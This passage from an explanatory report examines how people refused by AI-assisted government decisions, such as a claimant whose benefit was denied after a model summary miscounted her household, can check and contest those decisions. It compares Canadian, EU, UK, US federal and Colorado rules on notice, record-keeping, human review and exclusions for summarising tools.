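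The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. They did not have to show that any particular score was wrong. He also rejected the idea that fairness required SAS to publish its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body can't make a secret formula compatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to stop it from using the formula for such decisions. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

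Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the notices did not properly explain why. The state at first called the formula a trade secret, but the claimants in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) obtained it through their lawsuit. They could then show that the state had discarded most of the records it collected, built the formula on poor data, and not tested it adequately. The federal court held that the budget system was arbitrary and that the notices and appeals were unfair. The case covered about 4,000 people, many of whom could never have examined the formula themselves.

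Neither case applies fully to generated reasons. Both involved interests that the US Constitution protects, and a foreign visa applicant may not have such interests. And an expert can recalculate a score from a formula, but the closest equivalent for a summary is to compare it with the file. An agency can make that comparison possible by keeping the summary and the file, without disclosing how the model works.

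### What five sets of rules require

Legislatures and governments have started to specify what agencies and companies must record and disclose, but the rules differ in how much they require and when they apply.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers most federal departments. The Treasury Board revised it in June 2025 and gave older systems until 24 June 2026 to comply. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but the main duties for systems such as those that assess benefit claims now start on 2 December 2027. On 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's rules on solely automated decisions.

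US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Agencies had a year to apply its minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers areas such as lending, jobs, insurance and public benefits. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

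| Rules | Notice and reasons | Records | Human review and challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Notice beforehand; for most systems, refusals come with the system's role, its output and the main factors | Department documents the system's decisions | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels; clients learn how to appeal |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a high-risk system is in use; explanation on request under Article 86 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Trained people oversee the system |
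| UK Act | Information about significant, solely automated decisions | No specific decision record | Right to comment, obtain human intervention and contest |
| M-25-21 | No general duty to notify individuals | Impact assessment and monitoring of the system | Human review and appeal where appropriate |
| Colorado | Notice beforehand; the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Records that show compliance, kept for three years | Correction of false data; human review where "commercially reasonable" |

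Canada's directive asks for the fullest reasons, because it requires both an explanation of what the system did and a justification of the decision. But the directive is government policy, not a statute, so it is uncertain how far an applicant could enforce it in court. Falco suggests that people may have a "legitimate expectation" of human oversight, which could make oversight part of a fair procedure, but knew of no case that had tested this.

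None of the five expressly requires an agency to keep the draft of a refusal letter and an official's edits to it. The AI Act's logs are mainly for spotting risks and monitoring the system. They might contain what Marta needs, but they need only be kept for six months. Mehrara waited more than a year for her judgment in Canada, and CK's dispute over a phone contract lasted more than five years. Colorado's three-year retention period is safer, but its examples of records are version numbers, changelogs and notes on corrective changes, none of which would show what the model wrote about Marta.

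Colorado has the most useful definition of human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the software's output. Marta would have to read the application form as well as the summary. Enforcement is weaker, because only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must give a violator 60 days to fix a problem if he thinks it can be fixed. People who are refused get no new right to sue. They can ask to have false personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

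### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. He published a draft on 11 August (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*) and a revised one on 6 October. According to Byte Back (2026), the August draft set standards for when software "materially influences" a decision, what a notice after a refusal must contain and what counts as meaningful human review. It also specified what records employers need to keep to prove that they complied (Fisher Phillips, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*).

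The rules were still in draft at the hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with other laws. EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer advocates in asking for stronger rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should get at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around. Crenshaw also notes that the office had published no estimate of compliance costs. Both complaints are fair, since the law's details may arrive only days before it applies.

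A comment from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, comes closest to what Marta would need. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill observes that a rejected job applicant learns little from being told that the employer considered "employment information". If the applicant learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. Thornhill also proposes that employers record, at the time of the decision, what the human decision-maker actually considered, and separate the factors behind a system's output from their own reasons for acting on it. Thornhill doesn't claim that the law already requires these measures.

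### Tools that only summarise or draft

These laws mostly regulate software that decides, scores or recommends. They differ on whether they also cover a tool that only summarises evidence or drafts reasons, and Colorado's law addresses this most directly.

Colorado's law excludes any tool that someone uses only to prepare information for human review in administrative work, such as by summarising documents or drafting text. A second exclusion covers summaries for human review, but only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. Marta could argue that "household of three" is an inference and that it decided her claim. The office would answer that the first exclusion has no such condition. If the office wins, she gets no notice about the software and no right to human review under this law, even though the summary caused the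 refusal. If the software had also recommended a refusal and the official had relied on that, she would probably get both the notice and the right to review.

Canada's directive is broader because it covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. A summary of the evidence arguably assists that judgment, but the immigration department classes summaries as administrative work outside the decision. It is harder to argue that the directive covers a tool that only drafts a letter after an official has chosen the outcome and the grounds.

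In the UK, the new safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Home Office's asylum summaries would normally fall outside them because a caseworker decides each claim. A claimant could argue that a caseworker who merely accepted what a summary implied was not meaningfully involved, but only if they knew the summary existed. Under M-25-21, a summary could count as high-impact if it were a principal basis for the decision, but a letter drafted after the decision would not. The AI Act may exempt both summarising and letter-drafting tools because they do preparatory or narrow procedural work.

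California's new privacy regulations, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover even fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when a business uses software to substantially replace human decision-making. Where they do apply, a person can find out the specific output about her and how the business used it, which is more than Colorado's law guarantees.

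These exclusions are hard to justify because a summary can change a decision. Lawmakers have good reason not to regulate every spelling checker, but they could distinguish a tool that corrects the wording of a letter from one that selects which facts an official reads.

### The cost of keeping and reading records

Text takes little space to store. If the prompt, summary, drafts and logs for one refusal take up two megabytes, 100,000 refusals need 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Keeping old software usable is harder. If an agency rents a model, the supplier may withdraw it before an appeal begins, and then nobody can rerun the file. Brandes's test allows for this, as long as the agency records what can't be repeated and why. The agency could also run a sample of altered files soon after its decisions, while it still has the same model.

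Software can save the prompt, output and edits automatically, but only the official can note her grounds before she sees a draft. If that takes one minute per refusal, 100,000 refusals would require about 1,700 hours of officials' time, far less than the 25,000 hours that checking every refusal would take.

Record-keeping can also change how people behave. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who had seen such changes called them positive. But some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, and in one account staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Automatic logs that officials can't edit would make this harder, though an agency that controls the logs could still tamper with them.

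Privacy is a stronger reason to limit records. Marta's file includes her son's wages, and an asylum file may name relatives who are still in danger. Every extra copy and year of storage increases the harm a leak could do. Yet Robodebt required records going back about five years, and some faults become apparent only after many people have appealed. An agency could limit access to the full record, delete most of it once the time for appeals has passed, and keep a protected sample for later audits, though it would lose some evidence about faults discovered late.

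Trade secrets are a weaker objection to disclosure for language models than for scoring formulas. Marta doesn't need the model's internal settings to see that its summary counted her son. The prompt, summary and draft concern her case, and the agency can usually disclose them without revealing how the supplier built the model. Colorado lets companies withhold trade secrets but requires them to tell the person when they do. In the EU, an authority or court can examine the protected material.

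The record can also grow too long to use. If the office sends Marta 400 pages of logs, the sentence about her son may be in there, but she would be little better off than if the office had deleted it. The Canadian judge in *Mehrara* had a similar worry about making courts read every passing note. The office could sensibly put the letter first, with the facts and the rule, and attach the summary and a page that answers the ten questions. Marta, her adviser or the tribunal could ask for the prompt, drafts and logs if these documents left something unexplained. An agency will be tempted to have a language model write the page of answers too. If it does, somebody has to check that page against the record.
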